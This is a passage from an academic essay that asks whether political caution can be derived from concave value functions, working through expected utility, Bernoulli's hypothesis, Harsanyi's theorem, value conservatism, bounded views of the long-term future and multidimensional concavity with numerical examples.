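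Calling a value function "concave" therefore means something only once someone has named the quantity on the horizontal axis, fixed its units, and said how much better one outcome is than another. Brennan and Hamlin's argument works only if value is concave on the same axis on which the errors of reform average roughly zero. For a quantity such as the share of national income that a government spends, economists can check whether the errors average out by comparing past plans with results. They can't do this for "distance from the ideal society" until someone proposes a way to measure it.

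### When the numbers come from gambles

The vertical scale raises a more serious difficulty. Economists usually get a cardinal scale from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If someone's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the gamble she prefers. Her preferences determine everything about this function except its zero and its unit.

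To find the liberal's function, we could give the ideal a utility of 100 and a society at 10 a utility of 0. We then ask how likely the ideal must be before she would give up a guaranteed society at 3 for a gamble between those two. If she says 91 per cent, then society at 3 has a utility of 91. The idealist would accept the same gamble at 17.5 per cent.

If V is a function of this kind, its concavity only describes which gambles the liberal refuses, so it is circular to say that she refuses risky reforms because V is concave. The calculation only recovers caution that was already built into V. The claim that she is risk-neutral about value also becomes empty, because everyone who meets the conditions is risk-neutral about a utility function of this kind, however timid or reckless they are. Taylor's phrase "quasi-risk aversion" is meant to distinguish her caution from ordinary risk aversion,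 but on this reading there is no difference between them.

The argument would still have some use. If the liberal has settled views about simple gambles between two societies, she can use her utility function to work out what those views imply for a complicated reform with forty possible outcomes. She may find that a reform she was about to support is inconsistent with choices she is sure of. But the argument only helps her to be consistent, so it gives the idealist, who is equally consistent, no reason to become more cautious.

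The objection also bears on what kind of conservative the liberal is. Brennan and Hamlin distinguish the postural conservative, who differs from other people only in attitude, from the "substantive" conservative, who recognises some value that others do not. If curvature only reflects attitudes to gambles, the liberal and the idealist share the same values, and the liberal is a postural conservative whose caution we have assumed. If curvature measures how good societies are, her caution has a basis in value, but she and the idealist no longer value societies alike, because they disagree about how much is wrong with a society at 3. It is hard to see how both women could have the same values while one of them derives her caution from those values alone.

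### Measuring goodness without gambles

A defender of the argument can reply that we judge amounts of goodness all the time without thinking about chances. The liberal might ask which society is halfway in goodness between 6 and 0, so that moving from 6 to it would be as large an improvement as moving from it to 0. Suppose she thinks about how people would live in each society and answers 4.2. She then asks which society is halfway between 4.2 and 0, and answers 3. If 6 is worth 64 and 0 is worth 100, then 4.2 is worth 82 and 3 is worth 91, so her answers give V its shape without her considering any gambles.

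Such judgements may be rough, and people may find them harder to make than choices. Even if they are exact, we need another premise, Bernoulli's hypothesis, to connect them with policy. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) states this hypothesis as the claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expectation of good, which means that we should be risk-neutral about good.

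The name refers to Daniel Bernoulli, whose 1738 paper, *Specimen Theoriae Novae de Mensura Sortis*, dealt with the older rule that a gamble is worth the average of its payoffs. He observes that the usual demonstrations of that rule all depend on one hypothesis about two people who face identical risks. He replaced the average payoff with the average benefit the payoffs would bring, which may be smaller for a rich person than for a poor one. His rule makes people cautious about money, much as the square-root function made the village council cautious about grain.

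The hypothesis could be false. Suppose the liberal has a sister who thinks that goodness falls linearly, as 10 − x for societies between 0 and 10. Staying at 3 has a goodness of 7, and the toss between 0 and 6 has the same expected goodness. But the sister dislikes risk to goodness itself, so she ranks policies by the expected value of 20g − g², where g is goodness. Substituting 10 − x for g gives 100 − x², which is the liberal's V. The two sisters therefore make the same choice in every gamble, and we could not tell them apart from those choices alone.

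Only the liberal has quasi-risk aversion in Brennan and Hamlin's sense. She is neutral about risk to goodness, and her caution follows from how good the different societies are. Her sister's caution is built in, because her rule penalises spread in goodness. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function combines beliefs about goodness with attitudes to risk, so anyone asking whether caution is derived has to separate the two.

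### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known attempt to connect utility with goodness comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit two of his papers, from 1953 and 1955, with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. Both papers use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory to build a social welfare function, which ranks states of society. The 1953 paper sketches an argument in which an impartial observer compares societies as if she had an equal chance of being in each person's position, and so ranks them by average utility.

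A theorem in the 1955 paper does not use the observer. Suppose that each person's preferences among gambles, and society's, meet the conditions of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences match its members' whenever they all agree. Then society's utility function is a sum of utility functions that represent its members' preferences.

A case with two people shows why. Anna and Ben can each have a utility of 0 or 1. The first toss gives both of them 1 or both of them 0. The second gives 1 to Anna and 0 to Ben, or the reverse. Anna has an even chance of 1 in either toss, so she is indifferent between them, and so is Ben. Society must then be indifferent as well. If S is society's utility, with Anna's utility written first, this means that

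S(1, 1) + S(0, 0) = S(1, 0) + S(0, 1).

With S(0, 0) set at zero, the value to society of Anna and Ben both doing well equals the value of Anna alone doing well plus the value of Ben alone doing well.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that classical utilitarians had taken this addition for granted. They consider Harsanyi's arguments for it a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. Broome calls the result the Utilitarian Theorem and thinks it shows a remarkable link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality. He also thinks Harsanyi perhaps overstated his case in taking it to support utilitarianism.

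The dispute is about what Harsanyi's theorem adds up. Utilitarians want the sum of well-being, but the theorem adds up utilities that represent people's preferences among gambles. The two sums are the same only if people are risk-neutral about their own well-being, as Bernoulli's hypothesis says they are. Suppose Anna and Ben are risk-averse, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Utilitarians are indifferent between a society where both have a well-being of 50 and one where Anna has 100 and Ben has nothing. Harsanyi's sum is 14.1 for the first society and 10 for the second. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would also rank the first society higher. Without Bernoulli's hypothesis, the theorem is compatible with both utilitarianism and prioritarianism.

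Others may reject the assumption that society's preferences follow those of its members. The first toss leaves Anna and Ben equal however the coin lands, and the second always leaves them unequal. A society that cares about equality might prefer the first toss even though neither of them does. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, reinterprets the theorem as a claim about people's good and asks what it implies about the value of equality.

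If we accept its assumptions, the theorem limits where a government's caution can come from. Suppose a government adds up Anna's and Ben's utilities and takes the square root of the total, to be more cautious than they are. One policy gives each of them a utility of 10 for certain. Another gives both of them 22 or both of them nothing, depending on the toss of a fair coin. Both citizens prefer the second policy, which gives each an expected utility of 11. The government values the first at 4.5 and the second at 3.3, so it chooses the policy that both citizens like less. It can avoid such results only if its caution comes from the citizens' own utilities.

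Whether the government's caution is derived depends on why its citizens' utilities are concave. If they are concave because of how the citizens' lives go in different societies, the caution is derived. If the citizens simply dislike risk to their own well-being, the caution was already built into the utilities the government uses. Harsanyi (1978) argues in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* that the rationality postulates behind expected utility theory are inescapable for policy decisions. Even if he is right, those postulates require a government to maximise expected utility but don't establish whether utility measures good.

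### Broome's case for Bernoulli's hypothesis

Broome agrees that expected utility theory does not by itself supply a cardinal measure of well-being. He argues that we can still justify Bernoulli's hypothesis by considering together the different contexts in which we weigh goods against one another. People weigh what happens if a coin lands heads against what happens if it lands tails. In Harsanyi's theorem, the same scale is used to weigh one person's interests against another's, and Broome extends the reasoning to different times in a life. If one scale applies in all these contexts, it has a good claim to be the scale of good.

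This lets the liberal avoid the circularity. Suppose an official can, with certainty, either leave two similar regions both at 3 or move one to 0 and the other to 6. Adding up V gives 182 for the even arrangement and 164 for the uneven one, exactly twice the values of staying and tossing in the table. Adding up W gives 50 and 114.3, again twice the values in the table. The official can therefore use riskless choices between regions to find which curve describes her judgements, and then apply that curve to a risky reform. If she prefers the even arrangement but would take the toss, she isn't using the same scale for both choices.

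One weakness of the method is that she may prefer the even arrangement because she objects to inequality between regions. In that case, her preference is not evidence of the curvature of value within a region. Comparisons between times have a similar problem for anyone who cares whether life is getting better or worse.

I think the reply to the circularity objection succeeds in principle, if the liberal accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis and has grounds for V other than her own reluctance to gamble. Brennan and Hamlin's argument doesn't supply those grounds. If someone draws a concave curve because it seems sensible, and can't say what makes a society at 6 so much worse than one at 3, the curve's shape probably comes from her own caution.

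### Valuing things that already exist

A preference for the status quo can also come from value without depending on the curvature of the value function. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes valuing a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to oneself. Both differ from valuing it only for the amount of value it contains. Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten children. Job has reason to prefer that his first family had lived, however good the second one is.

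This view produces a different pattern of caution from a concave function. Suppose that value falls in a straight line, as 100 − 10x, and that existing institutions have an extra value of 20, which any reform destroys. Staying at 3 is worth 90. A modest reform that moves society to 2 is worth 80, so the value conservative refuses it. A more ambitious reform that moves society to 0.5 is worth 95, so she accepts it. That reform is still worth 95 if it has even chances of landing at 0 or 1, so the spread of its outcomes makes no difference to her.

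She would be more consistently cautious if the loss grew with the size of the reform. For example, if each unit of change brought improvements worth 10 but destroyed existing things worth 12, she would refuse reforms of every size.

The two kinds of caution differ when the outcome is certain. Nebel imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right without any disruption, since signs would change by magic and drivers would wake up remembering how to drive on the right. Many people would say that Britain's driving on the left is not in itself a reason to refuse. A concave value function gives no reason either, since the result is certain. Suppose the genie then offers to replace the University of Oxford with a slightly better university. The liberal, who cares only about how good the result is, accepts. Cohen's principle gives a reason to refuse, although other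 reasons may outweigh it.

Nebel also considers the Reversal Test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to detect irrational bias towards the status quo. The test is to ask someone who opposes raising some quantity whether she would favour lowering it. If she opposes both, she needs to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side, since that would be a surprising coincidence. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to people who oppose technologies that would increase human intelligence but would also oppose a decrease.

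Uncertainty can pass the test as an explanation, as can the costs of transition and deliberation, so a concave value function could justify opposing risky changes in both directions. The value conservative instead argues that a change in either direction would damage existing things of value, such as present ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for increasing intelligence may be stronger.

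Cohen presented his principle as opposed to consequentialism, since it tells us not to treat valuable things as mere means to promoting value. Nebel replies that an outcome may still be better, in one respect, because people in it preserve what they have reason to preserve. If so, an agent who maximises expected value can take account of preservation, but her value function must cover histories as well as states. For example, a society that built a new university on the site of an old one may be worth less than an otherwise identical society where the new university replaced nothing. Her caution would then be derived, but it would not be quasi-risk aversion.

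Philosophers disagree about why existing things would deserve this treatment. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel distinguishes existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism, raises problems for the first two, and suggests that the third can solve them.

O'Hara has more practical doubts. He asks what existence adds to something horrible, an objection Nebel's version can meet because it protects only valuable things. O'Hara also asks which status quo counts. During the Roman festival of Saturnalia, masters served their slaves, but a conservative assessing the status quo that week would presumably not want to make that arrangement permanent. And if a government can afford to save either its fishing industry or its steel industry, the fact that both exist does not help it choose.

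## What makes value level off, and what makes it accelerate?

A consequentialist who derives her caution from maximising expected value needs a reason for the shape of her value function other than her own reluctance to gamble. Many such reasons are facts about the effects of resources and policies, which economists or doctors can check without considering anyone's attitude to risk. Some support concave functions and others support convex ones.

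### Why value levels off

People who choose sensibly do the best things first. Suppose the village council can spend its grain on four projects that cost 10 sacks each. Feeding the children is worth 9, keeping seed for spring is worth 6, paying labourers to mend the bridge is worth 4, and brewing beer is worth 1. The council gets a total value of 9 from 10 sacks, 15 from 20, 19 from 30 and 20 from 40. The curve is concave because each batch of grain goes to the best project left, which is worth less than the one before. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls this a highly general reason to expect concave agents, since the best opportunities tend to run out as agents take them.

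The argument assumes that projects are small and that the council can do the best ones first. If the best project were a mill that took 40 sacks to build and ground no flour until it was finished, the first 30 sacks put into it would achieve nothing.

Value also levels off as needs are met. A hungry family gains more from a sack of grain than a well-fed family does, and any family can eat only so much.

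Harms often grow faster than their causes, and taxes, an example from Buterin's 2020 essay, show why. Suppose a market sells 100 sacks a week, and each coin of tax per sack stops 10 sales. When a sale is stopped, society loses what the buyer and seller would together have gained from it. A tax of 1 coin stops only sales that would have brought gains of between 0 and 1 coin, because any sale with a larger gain still goes ahead. The 10 lost gains average half a coin, so the total loss is 5 coins. A tax of 2 coins stops 20 sales with an average gain of 1 coin, so the total loss is 20 coins. In general, if a tax of t stops bt sales, the loss is ½bt². Economists call this the deadweight loss, and it quadruples when the tax doubles.

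A government that taxes one such market at 2 coins raises 160 coins and wastes 20. If it taxes two such markets at 1 coin each, it raises 180 coins and wastes 10.

A similar squared term appears near the top of almost any smooth peak, because the curve there is close to a parabola. This gives the liberal some independent support for V(x) = 100 − x² near her ideal. The argument doesn't apply to the idealist, whose function comes to a sharp point at the ideal, though she would have to explain why the first small flaw in a perfect society does so much damage. But the argument holds only near the peak, and a society considering an ambitious reform may be far from it.

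Finally, value may have an upper bound. A curve that keeps rising but never passes a certain height has to level off somewhere, because a rising convex curve eventually passes every height. The bound doesn't show where the levelling off begins.

### Why value accelerates

Some policies achieve little until they reach a threshold. Buterin's example is an epidemic lockdown that is only half effective. In a simple model of an infection that each patient passes on to three others, about 94 per cent of the population eventually catches it. If a lockdown cuts contacts by two-thirds, each patient infects only one other person and the epidemic dies out. If it cuts contacts by one-third, each patient infects two others and about 80 per cent of people catch the disease. Half the reduction in contacts prevents only about 15 per cent of the infections that the full reduction would prevent. A coin toss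 between no lockdown and the full one would leave about 47 per cent infected on average, compared with 80 per cent under the half-strength lockdown.

The model assumes that the restrictions stay in place throughout the epidemic and counts only total infections. A partial lockdown may be worth much more if it delays infections until a vaccine arrives or keeps hospitals from filling up.

Increasing returns also produce convex curves. A village of ten households can't keep a blacksmith busy, but a town of two hundred can, and its farmers then have better ploughs. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* notes in its comments that adding one unit of scale in industry often adds more than one unit of output. Such gains usually end at some point, as when a growing town runs short of good land or water.

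In a contest where the winner takes all, value jumps at the point of victory. Suppose an army of 100 faces two mountain passes, each with 60 defenders, and the larger force always wins. If the whole army attacks one pass, it gets through, but if it sends 50 soldiers to each, it fails at both. Elections work the same way. A party that expects 45 per cent of the vote against a single rival gains nothing from reaching 48 per cent. A bold campaign that is equally likely to add or lose 10 points gives it an even chance of winning. For a party at 55 per cent, the same campaign turns a certain victory into an even chance.

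The convexity in a contest applies to the contestants' own payoffs. If the two parties would govern equally well, an impartial consequentialist doesn't care which one wins, so the bold campaign gains her nothing. If the campaign also involves promises that would damage the country, she should oppose it even though it is the losing party's best strategy.

### Compromise or coin flip?

Buterin's test for telling the two shapes apart is to imagine a choice between a compromise and a gamble on the extremes. The Waiter's Pad's *Compromise or Coin Flip?* (2021) quotes him explaining it to the podcast host Julia Galef: given A and B, "would you take the compromise or the coin flip?" If A and B are two amounts of a policy, the compromise is better when

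V((A + B)/2) > ½V(A) + ½V(B),

which is Jensen's inequality for a fair coin. Taxes favour the compromise, while the lockdown and the army favour the coin flip. Galef's own example of an all-or-nothing choice is the time she took only two-thirds of a course of antibiotics for strep throat.

The horizontal axis in these examples is the amount of a policy that someone applies, so the test is mainly about whether to mix policies, and only secondarily about risk. When policies have convex effects, it is best to pick one extreme or the other, and that choice may involve no uncertainty. For example, a general who should not divide his army between two passes can study them and attack the more useful one, which is at least as good as tossing a coin to choose.

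Preferring compromise is also different from preferring the status quo. If a government has always taxed one market at 2 coins and left the other untaxed, the deadweight loss argument implies that it should change both tax rates.

The test also shows whether unpredictability helps or hurts when the government can't control how much of the policy it applies. Suppose it sets a tax of 1 coin, but corrupt collectors are equally likely to take 2 coins or nothing. The expected loss is then 10 instead of 5. Unpredictability helps with the lockdown. If the government orders people to cut their contacts by one-third, and they are equally likely to cut them by two-thirds or not at all, expected infections are 47 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they follow the order exactly.

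Uncertainty about what a given amount of a policy will do is a separate matter. Half a dose of an untested drug may be safer than a full dose, but that doesn't follow from the rule that moderate doses of familiar drugs work best. A compromise between two untried reforms can have less predictable effects than either reform if nobody knows how their parts will interact.

### Easygoing and fussy views of the future

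Whether value has an upper bound matters most when outcomes are very large. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many of the futures humanity might reach would be nearly as good as the best one, if humanity made no special effort to bring the best one about. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia is worth more than 0.9 on this scale, and a mostly-great future more than 0.5. They call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if it counts very few.

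Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at any time live happily and freely, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. This civilisation never leaves the solar system. Many people would say such a future already has most of the value of the best one.

If value is linear in resources, two galaxies full of good societies are twice as good as one, however many others exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible. A civilisation that filled every galaxy might still fall far short of that value, because they expect the best uses of resources to be much better than almost all the others. Linear views are therefore fussy about both the scale of a civilisation and how it uses its resources.

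Someone with a linear value function is also risk-neutral about the amount of resources put to good use, so she will accept a tiny chance of success if the prize is large enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of producing a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. The affectable universe contains about 10²² stars, so if both futures use their resources equally well, the gamble has roughly 10¹⁷ times the expected value of the guarantee.

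They find this conclusion fanatical, but a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* points out that someone can hope for a gamble without thinking it right to choose it. She might, for example, think it wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. A consequentialist who always maximises expected value can't make this reply, because she thinks she ought to choose whatever she ranks highest.

Even with linear value, she is cautious in some situations. An extra 1 per cent risk of extinction removes 1 per cent of the expected value of everything humanity might achieve, so she accepts a policy that adds this risk only if it would make the future more than about 1 per cent better, given survival. If society has a good chance of reaching the stars anyway, very few policies can be expected to do that. Someone whose value function is convex in resources might accept a high risk of extinction to settle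 space slightly faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "ultra-fanatical" and consider them very implausible.

### Can common sense supply an upper bound?

An upper bound on value avoids the fanatical conclusion. Suppose the value of good societies in r star systems is

V(r) = r/(r + 0.25).

One star system is then worth 0.8, and 10²² star systems are worth almost exactly 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on bounded views in a later example. Someone with this function would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia only for a gamble with a more than 80 per cent chance of the best future. Her view seems both cautious and easygoing.

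Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is hard to keep a bounded view easygoing. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can add only a minute amount to the total. A smooth concave curve is almost straight over so small a range, so in practice the view is linear. To avoid this, the bound has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. But on such a view, one option can count as better than another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some of them.

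A bounded view must also combine good things with bad ones. It could apply a separate bounded function to the total of each and add the results. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems but devotes the equivalent of one system to miserable lives. With the function above, the good lives are worth almost 1. If the same curve applies to misery, the miserable lives are worth −0.8, so the whole future is worth about 0.2 and isn't mostly great. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which MacAskill (2025) puts at $400 trillion in *Better Futures*, is about four millionths of a cent.

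Alternatively, someone could subtract the bad from the good and apply the bounded function only to the difference. This view is easygoing, but it also has odd results. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some larger number of happy galaxies. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value of that future from 0 to 0.8. And if the value of bad futures has no lower bound, even a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction preferable. If the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, as in one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of that future cancels out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

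They conclude that most plausible views are fussy and that the easygoing exceptions have serious problems. Their case against the bounded views they examine is strong, but there are other ways to combine good and bad lives. For example, someone could multiply the average quality of lives by a bounded function of how many there are. This view is easygoing, because one miserable star system among 10²² would hardly change the average. But it also implies that in a world where everyone is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder makes things better. That is an ugly consequence, but linear views have one too, fanaticism, so an ugly consequence can't be enough to rule a view out.

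The bounded view faces the same circularity problem as the liberal, because Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value by gambles. Saying that common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 only repeats the claim that we should not give it up for less than an 80 per cent chance of the best future. Anyone who proposes the curve still has to explain why the second good star system adds so much less than the first.

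Separability, the idea that the value of what happens in one region doesn't depend on what happens in others, gives an independent reason to accept the linear view. If happy lives near one star are just as good whether or not there are any near another, the obvious way to compare worlds is to add up the value of their regions. Even then, someone could be cautious about the total, as the liberal's sister was about goodness, unless she also accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis.

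### Variety as a reason for an upper bound

MacAskill has since proposed a reason why more of a good thing might add less value. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which came out of his work with Christian Tarsney, he argues that variety is valuable in itself. He compares two worlds with the same number of excellent lives. In the first, the lives are all different. In the second, they are all exact copies of the best life in the first. If only people's welfare mattered, the second world would be at least as good as the first, and he thinks that is mistaken.

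He pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel. Each experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, but each further experience in the same area adds less light. The value of a world with no bad experiences is the total brightness of the wheel. As a simple version, suppose n similar experiences have a combined value of n/(n + 1), and different kinds of experience don't overlap. Ten copies of one experience are worth about 0.91, while ten different experiences are worth 5. The wheel has a limited area, so total value has an upper bound. Forethought points out that a gamble with a tiny probability of success therefore can't have arbitrarily high expected value.

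Some of his arguments for variety have nothing to do with risk. He thinks most people would not choose to relive the same perfect experience forever, even if they could never get bored. The first creation of Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than any replica. If these judgements are right, they give a bounded view the independent support it lacked.

MacAskill also defends the view partly by citing its benefits for population ethics, though, which include avoiding fanaticism, and he chose parts of its structure to get the results he wanted. To that extent, he built the view's caution into the value function. *The Reified Referent*, a reply to the proposal, rejects the idea that a change can make a world better when no individual gains from it. Anyone who agrees with the reply will need another reason for an upper bound.

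The saturation view also has little bearing on ordinary politics. MacAskill assumes by default that value rises almost in proportion to the number of similar experiences until that number is large. Value would then level off only in very large futures, so a government deciding whether to reform its pensions couldn't use the view as a reason for caution.

### When a poor status quo justifies boldness

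Ordinary goods often have both a threshold and a point of satiation, so their value functions are S-shaped, convex at the bottom and concave at the top. In the epidemic, for example, each further cut in contacts prevents more infections than the last until contacts have fallen by two-thirds, after which further cuts prevent few. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* guesses that people's utility from resources is also convex at first and then concave, and that it becomes linear at the extremes, as people meet their own needs and altruism takes over.

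Suppose a village needs a good deal of grain before most families can survive the winter, and can't use more than 100 sacks. Let

V(x) = x²/50 for harvests up to 50 sacks,

V(x) = 100 − (100 − x)²/50 for harvests from 50 to 100 sacks.

The curve switches from convex to concave at 50 sacks, the inflection point. The council can keep its present farming methods, make a modest reform that is sure to add 5 sacks, or make a bold reform that is equally likely to add 20 sacks or lose 10. Both reforms add 5 sacks on average.

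| Present harvest | No reform | Modest reform | Bold reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sacks | 8 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 50 sacks | 50 | 59.5 | 57 |
| 80 sacks | 92 | 95.5 | 91 |

At 20 sacks the council should choose the bold reform, and at 80 sacks even no reform would be better than the bold one. The council's value function and decision rule are the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only one choice might wrongly conclude that the council was reckless or timid by nature.

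The odds it would accept also depend on the size of the harvest. With 20 sacks, it would stake the entire harvest on a gamble that pays 40 sacks if the chance of winning was better than 25 per cent. With 80 sacks, it would accept a gamble between 60 and 100 only if the chance of getting 100 was better than 75 per cent.

The inflection point is a reliable guide only for small gambles. A harvest of 60 sacks is on the concave part of the curve and has a value of 68. A gamble with an 85 per cent chance of about 70.7 sacks and a 15 per cent chance of nothing has the same average harvest but an expected value of 70.3. The council should take it, because a large enough gamble can include outcomes on the convex part of the curve. A straight line from zero just touches the curve at about 70.7 sacks. From that point upwards, but not below it, the council should refuse every gamble that leaves the average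 harvest unchanged.

This curve flattens at the bottom, so it supports O'Hara's remark about Syria, which the liberal's function did not. The case for gambling depends on how much worse things could get, and a society in a terrible state can still have a great deal to lose. A village with 20 sacks is close to the bottom of its curve, but a single failed reform could push a poor country at peace into civil war. Its government would need evidence that further decline would do little harm before it could treat the country's poverty as a reason to gamble.

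Even at the bottom of the curve, a spread of outcomes is valuable only because reliable progress is slow. If the council with 20 sacks could find a modest reform that was sure to add 10 sacks instead of 5, that reform would be worth 18, and the council should choose it over the bold one.

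## What if outcomes differ in several dimensions at once?

A pension reform changes how much retired people have to live on, how much tax workers pay and how long people work. To evaluate it, an agent needs a value function with one input for each dimension in which outcomes can differ. Concavity still means that spread lowers expected value, but the function has to be concave in all the dimensions together. A function that is concave in each dimension separately can still give some risky options a higher expected value than the certainty of their average outcome.

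### The matrix test

With two dimensions, x and y, we can picture V as the height of the land at each point on a map. V is jointly concave if it does not bend upward along any straight line across the map, including the diagonals. Jensen's inequality then applies when the point is uncertain, so a gamble is worth no more than getting its average outcome for certain.

Second derivatives give a test. V_xx measures how V bends when only x changes, V_yy does the same for y, and V_xy measures how much the slope in x changes as y rises. The matrix H arranges these numbers in a grid, with V_xx and V_yy on the diagonal and V_xy in the other two places. V is jointly concave if, at every point,

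V_xx ≤ 0, V_yy ≤ 0 and V_xx × V_yy ≥ V_xy².

The last condition limits how strongly the two dimensions can interact. With more than two dimensions, the test is that dᵀHd, the curvature in direction d, is not positive for any d.

The one-dimensional approximation, in which spread changes expected value by half the curvature times the variance, becomes

E[V(x + e)] ≈ V(x) + ½·trace(HΣ),

where x now stands for a whole list of coordinates and e for the list of errors. Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. (A covariance is positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction and negative when they tend to go in opposite directions.) The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With two dimensions, the change in expected value is

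½V_xx × var(e_x) + ½V_yy × var(e_y) + V_xy × cov(e_x, e_y).

The two variance terms are the losses from risk that also appear in one dimension, and the covariance term is new. If V is jointly concave, the sum of the three terms is never positive, whatever the covariance. If V curves upward in even one direction, errors in that direction raise expected value.

### Side effects add up

Suppose the liberal now cares about n features of society, such as its taxes, courts and schools. Her ideal for each is 0, and her value function is

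V = 100 − x₁² − x₂² − … − xₙ².

Each diagonal entry of H is −2, and the other entries are zero. If a reform disturbs every feature with an independent error of standard deviation s, the expected loss is n·s². The formula is exact here because V is quadratic.

Say she wants to move the tax system from 3 to 0, which is worth 9, and the reform leaves errors with a standard deviation of 1 in everything it touches. If it touches four institutions, including the tax system, the expected gain is 5. If it touches twelve, there is an expected loss of 3, even though the aim and the standard deviation of each error are the same. She therefore has a reason to prefer reforms with fewer side effects, even among equally ambitious ones.

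Having more dimensions doesn't make a reform less worthwhile if it improves all of them. If all twelve institutions stand at 3 and the reform aims each of them at 0, it gains 108 and loses 12. It beats the status quo whenever s is below 3, which is the same threshold as for one institution. The harmful disturbances are those to institutions where the reformer had little to gain.

The count also depends on how someone draws up the list. If the liberal splits "schools" into primary and secondary schools and gives each the weight that schools had before, disturbing the schools counts as twice the loss. She needs to weight each item by how much it matters, because a longer list doesn't by itself make a reform riskier.

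The liberal's expected loss is the same whether or not the changes to the twelve institutions are independent. If one mistaken theory moves all twelve by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, the expected loss is still 12. Covariance matters only when the value of one feature depends on the level of another, in which case H has nonzero entries off the diagonal.

### Why concavity in each dimension is not enough

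Suppose a village needs both grain and fuel to cook it. Let x and y be the supplies of grain and fuel, as fractions of what the village needs, and let the value be V = xy. When the fuel supply is fixed, V is linear in x, so uncertainty about the grain does not lower the expected value. The same is true for fuel when the grain supply is fixed.

H has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so V fails the last condition of the test, because 0 is less than 1. The surface is a saddle. It bends upward along a line on which both supplies rise together and downward along a line on which one rises as the other falls. The expected value is

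E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

so for given averages, risk matters only through the covariance.

A village with two wells, either of which can supply everyone, has the opposite problem. If x and y are now the shares of the village that each well could serve, a suitable function is V = x + y − xy, which equals 1 if either well works fully. Except in the top row of the table, each supply has an even chance of being 0 or 1.

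| Supplies x and y | Both needed, xy | Either enough, x + y − xy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each for certain | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both 1 or both 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| One is 1 and the other 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the village that needs both grain and fuel, a gamble that brings both or neither is twice as good as a sure half-supply of each, while a gamble that always brings exactly one is worthless. The village with two wells is best off when one well is sure to work. The risk to each supply is the same in all three gambles, so someone who studies the dimensions one at a time can't tell them apart.

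The function xy is only just concave in each dimension, because a straight line counts as concave. But strict concavity in each dimension isn't enough either. Take V = x^a·y^b, with a and b both positive. It is concave in x if a is at most 1 and concave in y if b is at most 1. For the last condition of the test,

V_xx × V_yy − V_xy² = ab(1 − a − b) × x^(2a−2) × y^(2b−2),

which is negative if a + b is greater than 1. V is therefore jointly concave only if a + b is at most 1. Doubling both supplies multiplies value by 2^(a+b), so if a + b is greater than 1, value accelerates as the two grow together.

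With a = b = 0.7, a village that has one unit of each supply has a value of 1. A coin toss that would either double its grain or destroy it has an expected value of 0.81, so the council refuses. It would refuse the same toss for fuel, and separate tosses for both would have an expected value of only 0.66. But a single toss that either doubles both supplies or destroys both has an expected value of 1.32, so the council should take it.

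A preference for balance can also look like caution. If the village can divide one unit of labour between growing grain and cutting fuel, V = xy is highest when it spends half a unit on each. A function is quasi-concave if a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two, which is a weaker condition than concavity. Quasi-concavity explains why the village divides its labour evenly, but it doesn't give the village a reason to avoid risk.

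### Correlation aversion

In economics, correlation aversion is a dislike of risks that go wrong together. *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) defines it with two coin tosses. In the first, a person loses either some wealth or some health, but not both. In the second, she loses both or neither. She is correlation averse if she always prefers the first toss, and correlation loving if she always prefers the second.

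Under expected utility, she is correlation averse if and only if V_xy is never positive. Let x be her wealth, y her health, k the loss of wealth and c the loss of health. She prefers to lose exactly one when

V(x − k, y) + V(x, y − c) ≥ V(x, y) + V(x − k, y − c).

Rearranging gives

V(x, y − c) − V(x − k, y − c) ≥ V(x, y) − V(x − k, y),

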